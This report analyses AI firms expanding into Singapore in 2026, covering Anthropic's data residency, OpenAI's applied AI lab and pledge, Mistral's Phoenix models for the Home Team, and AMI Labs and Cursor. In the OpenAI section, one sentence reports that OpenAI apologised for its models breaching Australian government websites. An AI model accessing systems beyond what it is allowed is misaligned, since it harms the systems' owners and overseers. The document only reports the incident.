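Suppose an employee of a Singapore bank asks Claude to summarise a loan application. The text goes to a data centre, where the model processes it and sends back a summary. If the data centre is abroad, the customer's financial details leave Singapore, and a foreign court or government may be able to demand any copy that remains there. If the model runs in Singapore, the bank can keep the whole exchange within the country, provided the supplier also stores its logs and backups there.

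Banks have to protect their customers' confidentiality and show their regulator that suppliers handle data properly. Public agencies hold tax and medical records, and some of their information must stay in the country. The location of a model's servers can determine whether banks and agencies may use it for their most valuable work or only for low-risk tasks such as drafting a press release.

Anthropic has met this demand elsewhere. Hanwha Solutions, a South Korean energy and materials company, uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, which Anthropic says meets Hanwha's strict rules on keeping data in the region. When Anthropic announced its Sydney office, it said it might add computing capacity in Australia through outside partners. According to COR Summit's summary of that announcement, companies and agencies in the region often asked for local data storage.

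Anthropic would probably do the same in Singapore. It sells Claude through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure (Anthropic, 2026), which all have data centres in the city, so it could rent capacity without needing permission for its own data centre. Two plausible reasons for the lack of a date are that the newest models need large numbers of the newest chips, which are scarce everywhere, and that every additional site holds another copy of the model that the company must protect from theft. Mann's remark does not make clear whether older Claude models already run in Singapore.

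Local servers would not free Singapore from American control over the technology. In mid-2026 the United States government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls, which restrict the sale of listed technologies to particular countries, companies or uses. Kenneth Tiong, an opposition member of Singapore's parliament, asked what Singapore's government would do about it. MDDI (2026) replied on 7 July that export controls and geopolitics would continue to shape access to frontier AI, and that Singapore would maintain partnerships with several providers. It also argued that only a small share of demand, such as advanced research and cybersecurity, needs the most capable models.

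By October Anthropic was again talking about bringing frontier models to Singapore, so it presumably expected the US government to allow this. A later US order could still apply to a model on a server in Singapore, and Anthropic could switch that model off. A bank that moves its work to a local copy of Claude therefore solves a data problem but still needs a second supplier.

### How much Singapore uses Claude

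Anthropic cited strong demand from businesses as its reason for the office. Its most quoted evidence is the Economic Index of 26 June 2026, which ranks Singapore second of 121 countries, behind Australia, in use of Claude.ai relative to population. Singapore's use was 5.81 times what its population alone would predict, according to AsiaOne.

Singapore is a small market despite its high rate of use. It has about 0.07 per cent of the world's people, so a ratio of 5.81 implies roughly 0.4 per cent of worldwide Claude.ai use, if the index takes the whole world's population as its base. Singapore is also a rich city with many office workers, and the index compares it with countries that include rural areas. London or San Francisco would presumably score very high on the same measure. Some of the recorded use may also come from people who connect through Singapore from places where Anthropic doesn't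 offer Claude, such as Hong Kong, though how much is unknown.

The figure is also weak evidence of business demand, because Claude.ai is Anthropic's own chat service and many companies instead use the models through a cloud provider or build them into their own software. Anthropic also cannot have chosen where to open first based on use per head, because Japan was only in the top quarter of countries for adoption when the Tokyo office opened.

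More than 1,500 officers at GovTech, the agency that builds the government's digital services, use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Shopee uses Claude in its customer service chatbots and to help employees write and correct code. The bank DBS is also introducing Claude.

Grab, the ride-hailing company, claims the largest measured benefit. It says a Claude-based assistant for its sales staff saves about 40,000 hours a quarter, Constantin reported. At 40 hours a week, that equals the work of about 77 full-time employees. The figure is believable for a company of Grab's size, but it was published without an explanation of how Grab measured it. Employees' own estimates of time saved, for example, tend to leave out the time they spend checking the AI's work. Grab also operates across Southeast Asia, so many of those hours were probably saved outside Singapore.

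All of these numbers come from Anthropic or its customers. They are enough to show that Claude had serious users in Singapore before the office opened, which makes the company's explanation credible. They don't show how much revenue those users bring in or how much a local sales team will add.

### GIC as investor and customer

GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, is one of the customers introducing Claude and also one of Anthropic's major investors. It first invested in September 2025, in a US$13 billion funding round. In February 2026, GIC and the investment firm Coatue led a US$30 billion round that valued Anthropic at US$380 billion, according to GIC (2026).

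In May Anthropic raised another US$65 billion at a valuation of US$965 billion. GIC was one of six co-leaders, behind four lead investors, and Temasek, Singapore's other large state investor, also took part. The company was valued at US$900 billion before the new money, so shares that GIC bought in February had gained about 137 per cent on paper in three and a half months. The size of GIC's stake is not public.

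Besides holding shares in Anthropic, GIC is a partner in a company that will help mid-sized businesses use Claude, starting partly with firms that the investors already own, according to a separate announcement by GIC (2026). GIC is also working with Anthropic and Macquarie, an Australian financial group, on data centres.

Anthropic had reasons to open the office besides GIC's money. It opened four others in the region first, and OpenAI's presence in the city gave it a strong commercial reason to follow. But the Singapore state now owns part of Anthropic, buys its products and helps to test its models for safety. A critical evaluation could lower the value of the state's investment. GIC and the AI Safety Institute are separate bodies, which reduces the risk of pressure. The institute could reduce it further by publishing its results even when they are unflattering.

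## OpenAI's applied AI lab

OpenAI was an early arrival in Singapore and had been there for 18 months when it announced a new lab in May 2026. It has pledged more than S$300 million and more than 200 technical jobs. The published summaries of Bloomberg's count of 40-odd firms don't mention OpenAI, so it is unknown whether the count includes it.

### A sales office first

In October 2024 OpenAI announced that it had started building a team in Singapore to support customers across Asia-Pacific and work with the region's governments. Weekly ChatGPT users in Singapore had doubled since January. Fortune (2024) reported that the company planned to hire no more than ten people before 2025. Its Singapore office, the company's second in Asia after Japan, opened that November.

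Oliver Jay, who runs OpenAI's international business, told EDB that Singapore "stood out quickly" because its use of ChatGPT per head was consistently among the highest in the world. Jay had also sat on the board of Grab, a Singapore company that signed a partnership with OpenAI in May 2024.

By late 2025, OpenAI's customers in Singapore included Grab, Sea, Singapore Airlines and the tourism board. OpenAI planned to have 50 to 70 staff there by the end of that year, mainly for sales and regional expansion, according to Coinlive's *OpenAI Makes Singapore a Key Hub for AI Expansion*. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, is a weak source for this, but OpenAI did not disclose its headcount and no better figure is public.

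### The three pillars of the agreement

MDDI and OpenAI signed their MOU for a joint initiative, "OpenAI for Singapore", on 20 May 2026, the day the government updated its national AI strategy. OpenAI sent its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, to the signing, which fits an agreement mostly about getting people to use the company's products. MDDI's *Singapore signs first Memorandum of Understanding with OpenAI* (2026) divides the work into three pillars.

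OpenAI's Applied AI Lab will build up a team of forward-deployed engineers and other technical specialists who help organisations in Singapore use OpenAI's models. OpenAI will also run a bootcamp that trains mid-career software engineers to do the same job.

Under "AI Talent for the Ecosystem", OpenAI will work with schools and universities on training and research. Teachers will get workshops and hackathons built around Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Technology workers will get access to Codex through AIxTech, an existing government training programme. Nurdianah reports in *OpenAI commits over $300 mil to help Singapore build applied AI base* that there will be up to 15,000 Codex accounts.

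"AI for All" includes applications that change how citizens deal with public services, technical help for startups, and workshops for small businesses and self-employed people. MDDI lists accelerator programmes for startups among the initiatives, while OpenAI (2026) says only that it will be "exploring" them.

### What the engineers do

The lab's engineers are supposed to help customers turn a promising AI trial into something their staff use every day, which many companies have failed to do. The trial may have used a tidy sample of data, for instance, while the real records are messy and spread over several old systems. Compliance officers also have to approve the result, and employees have to change how they work.

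Forward-deployed engineers begin by learning the customer's business, its computer systems and the rules it must follow. "You start almost like a student," Sharan Thangavel, who does this job at OpenAI, says in *The hottest new AI job* (Lee, 2026). The engineers then design, build and test a system with the customer's managers, technical staff and frontline workers. These projects take six weeks to six months. One of Thangavel's took six weeks and produced a sports platform where users can ask when the next football match is and get personalised recommendations.

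In October OpenAI announced that it was building a similar lab in Dublin. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab*, counts it as the company's second, which would make Singapore's the first. But MDDI calls the Singapore lab OpenAI's first outside the United States, which implies that there was an earlier American one.

MDDI names public services, finance, healthcare and digital infrastructure as the lab's main areas. OpenAI has also mentioned advanced manufacturing, connectivity and logistics, according to Nurdianah. With those added, the lab could work on all four of the government's AI Missions.

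### The 200 jobs

The sources disagree about what the figure of 200 means. MDDI says OpenAI will expand its team to more than 200 roles, a total that would include engineers it already employs. OpenAI says it will create more than 200 roles, which sounds like additional jobs. Lee says OpenAI plans to "hire or train" 200 forward-deployed engineers, which could include people who attend the bootcamp and then work for somebody else.

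The deadline is just as vague, since both MDDI and OpenAI say "the next few years". If that means three to five years, OpenAI has to add roughly 40 to 70 people a year.

OpenAI's plan for 200 forward-deployed engineers is large for Singapore. On 12 June 2026, Lee found at least 35 other vacancies for such engineers on the main job sites and company pages. Databricks, one of their larger employers, had about 30 in the city and wanted about 30 more by the end of the year. The job involves both writing software and persuading sceptical clients, such as hospital managers, and few people can do both. The bootcamp therefore probably helps OpenAI's own hiring as much as it helps the country.

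### What the S$300 million consists of

OpenAI has not disclosed how it will divide the $300m between salaries, computing credits, training and grants, and MDDI's announcement doesn't give a breakdown either. OpenAI gave no timeframe for the money, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits $300m to boost AI skills*. *OpenAI to open Singapore AI lab as Apac investments ramp up* (Cheng, 2026) describes the partnership only as "multi-year".

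OpenAI's official pledge is in Singapore dollars and was worth about US$234 million in May. The subheading of Cher (2026), *OpenAI grapples with surging startup demand in Apac*, gives the pledge in US dollars instead, as more than US$300 million, or about S$385 million. The official figure is surely correct.

Salaries give a rough estimate of how much of the money would go on running costs. A recruiter told Lee that a mid-career forward-deployed engineer in Singapore earns at least S$120,000 a year. Databricks advertised at least S$20,700 a month, or about S$248,000 a year, and OpenAI probably pays closer to that. If the team grew steadily from nothing to 200 people over three years and stayed at that size for two more, OpenAI would pay for 700 person-years of work. That would cost between S$84 million and S$174 million before bonuses, shares and pension contributions.

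OpenAI has been negotiating for about 100,000 square feet of offices. Prime space in the business district rents for roughly S$12 per square foot a month, so rent would add about S$14.4 million a year, or S$72 million over five years. Salaries and rent together would come to between S$156 million and S$246 million, or half to four-fifths of the pledge.

The Codex accounts would be a small item. If each were priced at US$20 a month, 15,000 accounts would come to US$3.6 million a year, and they would cost OpenAI less than that to provide.

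OpenAI could spend S$300 million in Singapore just by opening the lab and running it for five or six years. That would still bring significant income to local engineers and landlords, but the phrase "strengthen Singapore's AI ecosystem" might wrongly suggest a S$300 million fund for the country's startups and schools. OpenAI will recover part of its spending if the lab's customers pay for the engineers' time, but it is unclear whether they will.

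Nobody will be able to check whether OpenAI has kept its pledge unless the company publishes a time period and a breakdown. Databricks included a three-year period and a staff target in its pledge, so anyone can check the result in 2029.

### The space in Shaw Tower

OpenAI said in May that it expected to need more office space as its team grew. In August, *OpenAI steps up Singapore footprint, in talks to lease 100,000 sq ft* (Rashiwala and Young, 2026) reported that the company was negotiating for five floors of Shaw Tower, a new 32-storey building on Beach Road. The five floors make up almost a quarter of the tower's office space. Anthropic, by comparison, had taken about 100 desks in a serviced office.

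OpenAI was still negotiating the lease on 20 September, according to a Financial Times report summarised by ifeng, a Chinese news site, and there is no public sign that it has signed. Only 3.1 per cent of Singapore's most sought-after offices were empty at the time, the lowest share in 13 years, and the next large batch of new buildings is not due until 2028. OpenAI would have trouble finding five adjoining floors elsewhere, so it has good reason to complete the deal.

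The number of people who would work there depends on how much space OpenAI gives each person. The ifeng summary gives a maximum of about 800. Another guide is OpenAI's office in Dublin, where it leased 88,000 square feet in July. It planned at the time to hire 250 people, and raised that figure to 450 in October. It had more than 120 employees in Ireland in October, so the table below assumes that the new jobs are in addition to 120 existing ones.

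| Basis for the estimate | Square feet per person | Staff in 100,000 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Dublin, with the July hiring plan (370 staff) | 238 | 420 |
| Dublin, with the October hiring plan (570 staff) | 154 | 650 |
| Maximum for Shaw Tower in the ifeng summary | 125 | 800 |
| Databricks in Singapore (500 staff in 32,000 square feet) | 64 | 1,560 |

The office could plausibly have 400 to 800 people if OpenAI fills all five floors and gives most of them their own desk. The Databricks figure is probably too high for OpenAI because it seems to depend on many employees being with customers or at home on any given day. But the lab's engineers will also spend much of their time with customers, so the number could exceed 800.

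Even 400 is twice the number of jobs OpenAI promised for the lab. The rest of the space could be for sales, support and regional management, or OpenAI may want room to grow because office space is scarce. The lease would be stronger evidence of its intentions than the MOU, because tenants usually still owe rent if their plans change.

### Changes at the top

In August OpenAI hired Sandhya Devanathan, who had run Meta's business in India and Southeast Asia, as vice-president for Southeast Asia and Australia. The post is new and based in Singapore. It covers consumer growth, sales to companies, partnerships, operations and dealings with regulators, according to The Pioneer's *Sandhya Devanathan exits Meta after a decade to join OpenAI* (2026). She started in October, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Names Sandhya Devanathan to Lead Southeast Asia and Australia* reported, and answers to Kiran Mani, OpenAI's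 managing director for Asia-Pacific.

The company has lost senior people in the region too. Lee Sanghyun, its head of public policy for Asia-Pacific, joined from Google in April and was leaving by early October, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI’s Singapore-based Asia-Pacific policy head to leave after 6 months* (2026). The reasons are not known. The news came the same month OpenAI apologised for its models' breaches of Australian government websites, when it needed someone who knew the region's regulators. Dale Finlay, now head of Anthropic's Singapore office, had also left OpenAI after six months.

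The MOU is vague, with no budget or timetable, so much depends on whether the people who negotiated it stay to carry it out. The two departures therefore matter, though they are too few to show a pattern.

### Progress by December

OpenAI has not published how many of the 200 roles it has filled, but it had the most vacancies of any company in Tech in Asia's June tracker. In July, Cher reported that OpenAI's startups team for Asia-Pacific had just over ten members and was growing. Thomas Jeng, who leads the team, said he returned from a week away to 800 emails, which suggests strong demand from startups.

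On 23 September OpenAI and Grab launched a two-year programme to teach practical AI skills to 30,000 of Grab's drivers, couriers and merchants. It is the clearest new project, though only loosely connected to the lab. The programme began in Singapore and is due to reach five other countries by the end of 2027, so only some of the 30,000 will be in Singapore. It resembles the workshops for small businesses promised in the MOU.

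The lab has not yet announced a finished system for a hospital, bank or public agency in Singapore. Six months is a short time, since a single project can take that long, and customers such as banks often prefer to keep their systems private. If the lab still hasn't named a project by the end of 2027, that would be harder to excuse.

For five months, Singapore was the only place outside the United States that OpenAI had chosen for such a lab. Singapore loses nothing directly from the Dublin lab, which OpenAI was still building in October, but Dublin gives the company a second overseas location where it could place more engineers.

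### Dependence on one supplier

The published warnings are mostly about American models in general. In June, after the American order against Anthropic's models, Ang wrote that Singapore could lose access to OpenAI's most powerful models as well. A hospital that had rebuilt its admissions around an OpenAI model would then have to replace the model in a hurry.

The government addresses this by working with several suppliers, and it also has agreements with Google and Anthropic. This gives some protection if one company raises its prices, has a long outage or goes bankrupt. It gives much less protection against a US government order, because all three companies are American. To guard against such an order, Singapore would need models from other countries or open-weight models that it can run itself.

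Individual customers can become dependent on OpenAI much faster than a country can. Circles, a Singapore telecoms company, chose to build a new AI platform with OpenAI from scratch, under a joint plan that includes OpenAI's future models and features. In an article republished by EDB, Circles' vice-president of product, Gaurav Tandon, argued that adding AI tools to the old systems would not have fixed their disconnected data. That is a sensible reason, but if Circles moved to a competitor, it would have to replace every feature it uses that only OpenAI offers.

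Some of the lab's work would still be useful if a customer switched to another company's model. Once engineers have cleaned up and connected a hospital's records, any company's model can use them. But instructions written for one model usually need rewriting for another, and somebody has to check the whole system again. A customer can reduce this work by keeping its own test cases and occasionally running them on a competitor's model. Public agencies that work with the lab would be wise to provide for both in their contracts from the start.

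## European arrivals: Mistral and AMI Labs

Mistral AI opened its Asia-Pacific headquarters in Singapore on 20 November 2026, eleven days before Bloomberg published its count. Three former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded the company in Paris in April 2023, and it became known for its open-weight language models. When the headquarters opened, Mistral already had dozens of staff in Singapore and had worked for the government there for well over a year. AMI Labs, the other prominent European arrival, is much younger and has no products for sale yet.

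### Mistral before the headquarters

Singapore's defence ministry approached Mistral in 2024, when the company had about 20 employees. Geoff Soon, Mistral's vice-president of revenue for Asia-Pacific, said the ministry's message went into a spam folder and the company noticed it only after a phone call (Ang, 2026, *Mistral opens Asia-Pacific headquarters in Singapore, betting on ‘sovereign AI’*).

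Arthur Mensch, Mistral's co-founder and chief executive, later said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that the company planned to open an office in Singapore, Verdict reported. Verdict converted €15 million into $15.6 million, an exchange rate that fits January 2025 but not January 2026. Computer Weekly's *How Mistral is driving growth through open source and enterprise AI* then described the office as recently established, so it probably opened in 2025.

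Mistral had around 40 staff in Singapore in May 2026, and Mensch planned to have 100 by the end of the year (Young, 2026, *Mistral AI opens regional HQ in Singapore, seeks to fill 200 roles*). The company raised money for the expansion in September, when Samsung led a €3 billion funding round that valued Mistral at more than €21 billion (Cher, 2026, *Mistral raises record 3 billion euros in Samsung-led round*).

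Mistral plans to have 200 people in the region by 2027, most of them at the new headquarters. The 200 is the planned total, although Young's headline could suggest 200 vacancies. That total is more than double the current regional team, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral AI installe à Singapour son siège Asie-Pacifique, tourné vers l’IA souveraine* (2026), so Mistral had fewer than 100 people in all of Asia-Pacific on the opening day. It was therefore still short of Mensch's 100 in Singapore, with six weeks of the year left. The plan adds a little over 100 jobs, some of them outside Singapore, and "by 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year.

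Like Databricks, then, Mistral is in Bloomberg's count because it enlarged an office it already had.

### What the office does

Soon, a vice-president of revenue, told Ang that more than 70 per cent of the Singapore team are forward-deployed engineers and scientists. Soon also told Young that the office is "not a sales and marketing team", and the job mix supports this. The scientists work on the models, and the engineers build agents, which are systems that use a model to carry out a task in several steps.

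Mistral's Singapore office is best described as a regional headquarters with an applied AI lab that does some research. Mistral calls it an "extended Science Hub" and says it will develop frontier models there for the region's public sector, high-tech manufacturers and robotics companies. That description is generous, because the best-documented model from the Singapore partnerships is an adaptation of one that Mistral had already trained. But the adaptation went much deeper than the usual fine-tuning, which is a short round of extra training on a customer's examples.

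Robotics is the newest part of the work. In July Mistral released Robostral Navigate, a model that steers a robot using a single colour camera. It has 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It is unclear how much of the model, if any, the Singapore team built.

Soon told Young that Mistral chose Singapore partly because decades of multinational manufacturing there have created a pool of technical workers to hire from. Mistral intends to recruit about half its people locally and half abroad. Its government customers were probably a bigger reason. According to Le Monde Informatique, two Singapore agencies were among the first organisations to have Mistral customise models for them.

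### Models for the armed forces

In March 2025, Singapore's defence ministry, its technology agency (DSTA) and DSO National Laboratories agreed to develop generative AI with Mistral, according to Defensemirror.com's *Singapore’s Defence Ministry Partners with France’s Mistral AI to Develop Generative AI* (2025). DSO is Singapore's largest defence research organisation, with more than 1,800 engineers and scientists. The models are meant to help the Singapore Armed Forces make sense of information and plan missions. AI Singapore, the national AI research programme, helps with the local context, according to Mistral AI's *MINDEF augments decision support capabilities with Mistral* (2026).

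The partners are fine-tuning existing Mistral models and have also built a new mixture-of-experts model. This type of model contains many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. It can therefore store a lot of knowledge with much less calculation per answer than an ordinary model of the same size. DSO trained its model with Forge, the training system Mistral sells. Hai Leong Chieu, a senior DSO researcher, said in Mistral AI's *Building sovereign defense AI* that access to Mistral's expertise in mixture-of-experts models had sped up the work.

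*法國獨角獸 Mistral AI 設新加坡為亞太總部 擴編 200 人研發團隊* (方, 2026) reports that a second phase concerns small reasoning models for unmanned vehicles. Small models suit drones, which can't carry a rack of servers and may lose their radio link. Asia Pacific Defence Reporter reported that DSTA is also working with Mistral on agents and on models that interpret images, to develop autonomous systems. It is unclear how large the DSO model is and whether soldiers use it yet.

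### Phoenix

Much more is public about Phoenix, a family of models for Singapore's police, civil defence, prison and immigration services, known together as the Home Team. The customer is the Home Team Science and Technology Agency (HTX), part of the home affairs ministry. In May 2025, HTX announced a contract for Mistral to supply expertise in training models and Microsoft to provide the technology platform (HTX, 2025).

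Phoenix 1.0 Small has 24 billion parameters and handles text. Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium, which HTX launched in April 2026, has 123 billion and also reads images, charts and scanned documents. Both run on HTX's own servers, which have no internet connection. The models can't look anything up online, so HTX had to train the knowledge into them.

*Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (Ray, Jawad, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team did this. They began with Mistral Medium 3.1 and trained it further on a trillion tokens (fragments of words or images), with extra weight on Singapore's laws and Southeast Asian languages. Next they taught it to handle long documents and answer questions. They then trained it on 22 billion tokens of Singapore material, including pictures captioned by local people, because an ordinary captioning program might write "playground" where a Singaporean would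 recognise the dragon playground in Toa Payoh. Finally, they trained it to prefer the kinds of answer that human reviewers had ranked highest.

The team compared the result with those of other open-weight models of similar size. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Phoenix and Qwen 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Test | Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
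| Singapore law | 86 | 61 |
| Singapore government and policy | 93 | 80 |
| Home Team terms and operations | 91 | 87 |
| Reading comprehension in Malay | 93 | 92 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 59 | 87 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 50 | 96 |
| Programming (LiveCode) | 32 | 43 |

The 25-point lead in law is large, and it is what HTX wanted. HTX wrote the first three tests itself, although it removed overlapping text from the training data. None of the models could search the web during the tests, which matches HTX's offline servers. An organisation with an internet connection could let Qwen look up the statute.

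Phoenix is far behind on science and mathematics. The team's own scores contradict Giam's (2026) claim, in the HTX website article *Meet Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium*, that the model solves complex general problems at a level comparable to the world's leading systems. Phoenix also takes much more computation to run than Qwen, since it appears to use all 123 billion parameters for every token, while Qwen uses 10 billion of its 122 billion.

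HTX has put Phoenix-VL into Teammate, the Home Team's internal chatbot, and lets its programmers build applications on the model. According to Giam, the model processed "millions of tokens" and received thousands of requests from those programmers in roughly its first six weeks. The technical report recommends a setup of four Nvidia chips that serves 64 people at once at 45 tokens a second each, or 2,880 tokens a second in total. The reported use is light, because one such machine could write a million tokens in about six minutes.

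Officers are supposed to treat the output as a draft, which is sensible given that Phoenix scored only 0.619 out of 1 on a separate test of how factual its answers about legislation were. Comparable open-weight models scored much lower.

Under a wider agreement that HTX (2026) announced in April, Mistral and HTX will also put AI into humanoid robots, analyse video and defend HTX's networks. These projects could occupy Mistral's Singapore staff for years, but they also make the office heavily dependent on a few security agencies.

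### Sovereign AI in Mistral's terms

Mistral sells these projects as sovereign AI, which its *Mistral x HUMAIN* (2026) defines as AI that keeps "data, intelligence, compute, and operations under the customer's control". "Intelligence" means the models and whatever they learn from the customer's work. HTX is a good test because it has gone further than most customers could.

| Control over | What Mistral promises | What HTX has | What HTX still needs from others |
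|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Data stay within limits the customer sets | Data stay on its own servers | Little, while the servers are offline |
| Models | The customer adapts open weights and keeps the result | The Phoenix weights | Newer base models, so far from Mistral |
| Computing | The customer chooses the machines and the country | NGINE, its own computing centre | Nvidia chips |
| Operations | The customer runs and improves the system itself | Nearly 300 AI scientists and engineers | Mistral's training platform and specialists |

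Under this promise, Phoenix would keep working even if Mistral went bankrupt or the French government banned the company from dealing with Singapore. Users of the two Claude models that Anthropic had to suspend in mid-2026 had no such protection.

Phoenix would lose its source of future upgrades. Ray and colleagues built it on one Mistral model and trained it to imitate the answers of a larger one, Mistral Large 3. AI models become outdated quickly, so HTX would want a newer base within a year or two. It could switch to another open-weight model and repeat the training with its own data and staff. That would take time and computing power, but HTX now has people who know how to do it, which may be the most valuable thing it got from the partnership.

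HTX's dependence on American hardware is harder to escape. HTX built NGINE with Singapore's ST Engineering and three American companies, Google, Nvidia and Nutanix, according to a speech by K. Shanmugam reported in The Star's *Singapore Home Team to develop space satellite, humanoid robots, more AI* (2026). It has since signed an agreement with Nvidia on future versions. A change in American export controls could prevent HTX from buying more chips, though the ones it already owns would keep working. Mistral can't remove this dependence, because its own cloud service, Mistral Compute, also runs on Nvidia's designs.

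HTX keeps sensitive work on its own machines and uses commercial clouds for the rest, and it doesn't claim complete independence. At a Mistral conference in Paris in May, its chief executive, Chan Tsan, called sovereignty a spectrum of choices, according to Giam (2026) in *Why sovereign AI is key to scaling public safety impact*.

### Customers without their own computing centre

A bank or manufacturer that has Mistral run the models gets much less control. Since August Mistral has let customers choose where its own servers process their requests, but Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) listed only Europe and the United States. A Singapore bank that used either would be sending its data abroad, which sovereign AI is supposed to avoid.

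A customer could instead run the model itself or go through a local partner. Mistral has an agreement with RE:AI, the AI cloud business of the telecoms company Singtel, which has data centres in Singapore, Johor and Batam, according to Compare the Cloud's *Singtel's RE:AI and Mistral AI agree sovereign AI cloud deal for Singapore*. Johor is in Malaysia and Batam is in Indonesia, so a customer with strict rules on where its data is held would have to specify the site in its contract. The two companies also plan a joint engineering centre in Singapore.

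Open weights are not always free. NVIDIA's *Mistral Medium 3.5* lists a licence with an annual revenue threshold of US$20 million. Any sizeable bank earns far more than that and would presumably have to negotiate a commercial licence with Mistral.

As a French company, Mistral is also outside Washington's direct control, which is attractive after the events of 2026. For a government that already buys from three American AI companies, the main benefit of adding a French one is that an order from one government is unlikely to cut off all four. But France and the European Union could also restrict exports of future models, and Mistral could change hands, although Mensch has said that it is not for sale. Its largest shareholder after a 2025 funding round was the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, with about 11 per cent, according to IT之家's *法国人工智能企业Mistral AI在新加坡设立亚太总部，为政府开发定制AI模型* (2026).

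### Competition from free Chinese models

Anyone can download a Qwen or DeepSeek model and run it offline in Singapore, which gives them the same control over data and computing that Mistral offers. Singapore's national research programme and at least one of its big banks already build on Chinese models, as Ang noted.

Marjorie Janiewicz, Mistral's chief revenue officer, answered this by pointing to service. A working system needs a model, software to run it and turn it into applications, and engineers who sit with the customer. Janiewicz told Ang that Chinese suppliers usually lack at least one of these. This is plausible, since many companies struggle to get past a trial, but the customer can buy the missing parts elsewhere. *Mistral AI deepens Singapore push with HTX & Singtel* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that NCS and ST Engineering, two large Singapore technology companies, began working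 with Mistral in 2026. Their engineers could presumably deploy Qwen just as well.

In August, Mistral announced that its platform would run GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, under the same regional controls as its own models. This suggests that Mistral expects to earn its money from hosting and engineering even when the model comes from a competitor.

Mistral can compete on quality. Its newest model, Mistral Large 4, beat DeepSeek Flash V4.1 and GLM 5.3 on an index of coding agents, according to Ang. The Phoenix results don't settle the question either way, because they compare a Mistral model that had a trillion tokens of extra training with a Qwen model without it. If HTX had started from Qwen, its model might have been equally good on Singapore law and much better at mathematics.

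According to Mistral AI's *Mission‑focused AI* (2026), HTX also chose Mistral because it wanted a supplier that would share its research methods as well as its weights and send scientists to work alongside HTX's own. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company doing that inside Singapore's security services, or an American one handing over the weights of its best model. Mistral's position is therefore strong in defence and policing but much weaker with ordinary businesses, which can use a free model and hire a local contractor.

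### AMI Labs

AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) has made a much smaller commitment to Singapore, and for different reasons. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, co-founded the company after leaving Meta at the end of 2025. He is executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun is chief executive.

AMI Labs was less than three months old when it announced on 10 March 2026 that it had raised US$1.03 billion. Investors valued it at US$3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Two of the investors, Temasek and Sea, are from Singapore.

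AMI is trying to build world models, which learn to predict what will happen next in a scene, whereas language models learn to predict the next word in a text. AMI trains its models mainly on visual material, from which they form a simplified internal picture of how things behave. A machine with such a model could predict the result of each possible action and choose the best one. LeCun told EDB that the company's prototypes already have some common sense. For example, they flag a video as impossible if it shows a thrown ball turning into a cube.

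AMI's headquarters are in Paris. Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We’re Building AI All Wrong* reported that the company planned further offices in New York, Montreal and Singapore, and the investor Serena lists all four cities as its locations. There is little sign of a large operation in Singapore. A staff chart by French Tech Journal lists a senior research scientist there, so the plan has at least begun, but the chart was compiled by an outsider and may miss people. AMI therefore qualifies for Bloomberg's count because of its announcement, though its actual presence could be a handful of researchers.

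LeCun's stated reasons were the company's links and partners in Singapore and the rest of Asia, and a talent pool he called "great". In The Star's *AI ‘godfather’ raises US$1bil for start-up* (2026), he also described the Singapore investors' money as important to the venture. Having Temasek and Sea as shareholders in the city gave AMI an obvious reason to consider an office there, though nobody has said that either asked for one in return. Customers are unlikely to have been the main attraction, since in September Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice-president of world models, said the company was still in a research and building phase and would not discuss product plans, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

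A lab like this needs few people, but research jobs are rare at AI companies in Singapore, so even ten AMI researchers would be a noticeable addition. AMI could also move them easily, because their work would not depend on a local customer.

### Other European companies

PhysicsX, the London engineering company that launched its regional hub in October, is more clearly a European newcomer than Mistral is. If Bloomberg counted PhysicsX, about five of the roughly eight European companies remain unidentified.

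Some European activity falls outside the count. According to an article republished by EDB, Thales, a French defence and electronics group, announced an AI centre in Singapore during President Emmanuel Macron's state visit in May 2025. Thales had been a partner of HTX since 2020, five years before Mistral signed its first contract there.

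## American startups that chose Singapore for their first Asian office

Bloomberg's article named Anthropic, Databricks, Cursor and Harvey among the American companies that came to Singapore in 2026. It also reported that most of the American newcomers chose the city for their first office in Asia. Of those four, only Cursor seems to have done so. Anthropic already had four offices in the region, Databricks had been in Singapore for at least two years, and Harvey had already opened offices in Sydney and Bengaluru. The claim could still be right, because most of the roughly 20 American companies counted as newcomers are smaller and get less press.

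### Cursor and Aaru

Simon Green opened Cursor's Singapore office in early May 2026. The company then had about 800 employees, all in San Francisco and New York, according to *AI coding startup Cursor is hiring for 200 roles in one region* (Goel, 2026). Singapore was therefore almost certainly its first location in Asia. The office began with one person, and the second hire was to be a recruiter.

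Cursor planned to hire 200 people within six months in Singapore, Japan, India, Sydney and Melbourne. It gave no figure for Singapore alone, and none of the about 90 vacancies on its website in mid-May were in Singapore. When the six months ended in November, there was no public figure for how many people had joined.

The work is mostly selling the product and helping customers use it. Cursor's vacancy for a *Regional Director, Commercial Sales* is for a manager of salespeople who pursue fast-growing internet companies across Southeast Asia. Cursor's *RVP, Solutions Architect APJ* (2026) describes a technical team that looks after the largest customers after they sign. Cursor named no customers in Singapore when it arrived. It cited strong demand across the region, and its first target markets also included Japan, South Korea, India, Indonesia, Australia and New Zealand (Tarre, 2026, *Cursor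 names Simon Green APJ President for expansion*).

Cursor may not be a separate company for long. In April SpaceX obtained the right to buy it for US$60 billion. A later job advertisement under Cursor's logo is for a sales manager in SpaceXAI's Singapore office, which suggests the two businesses have at least begun to combine their sales teams.

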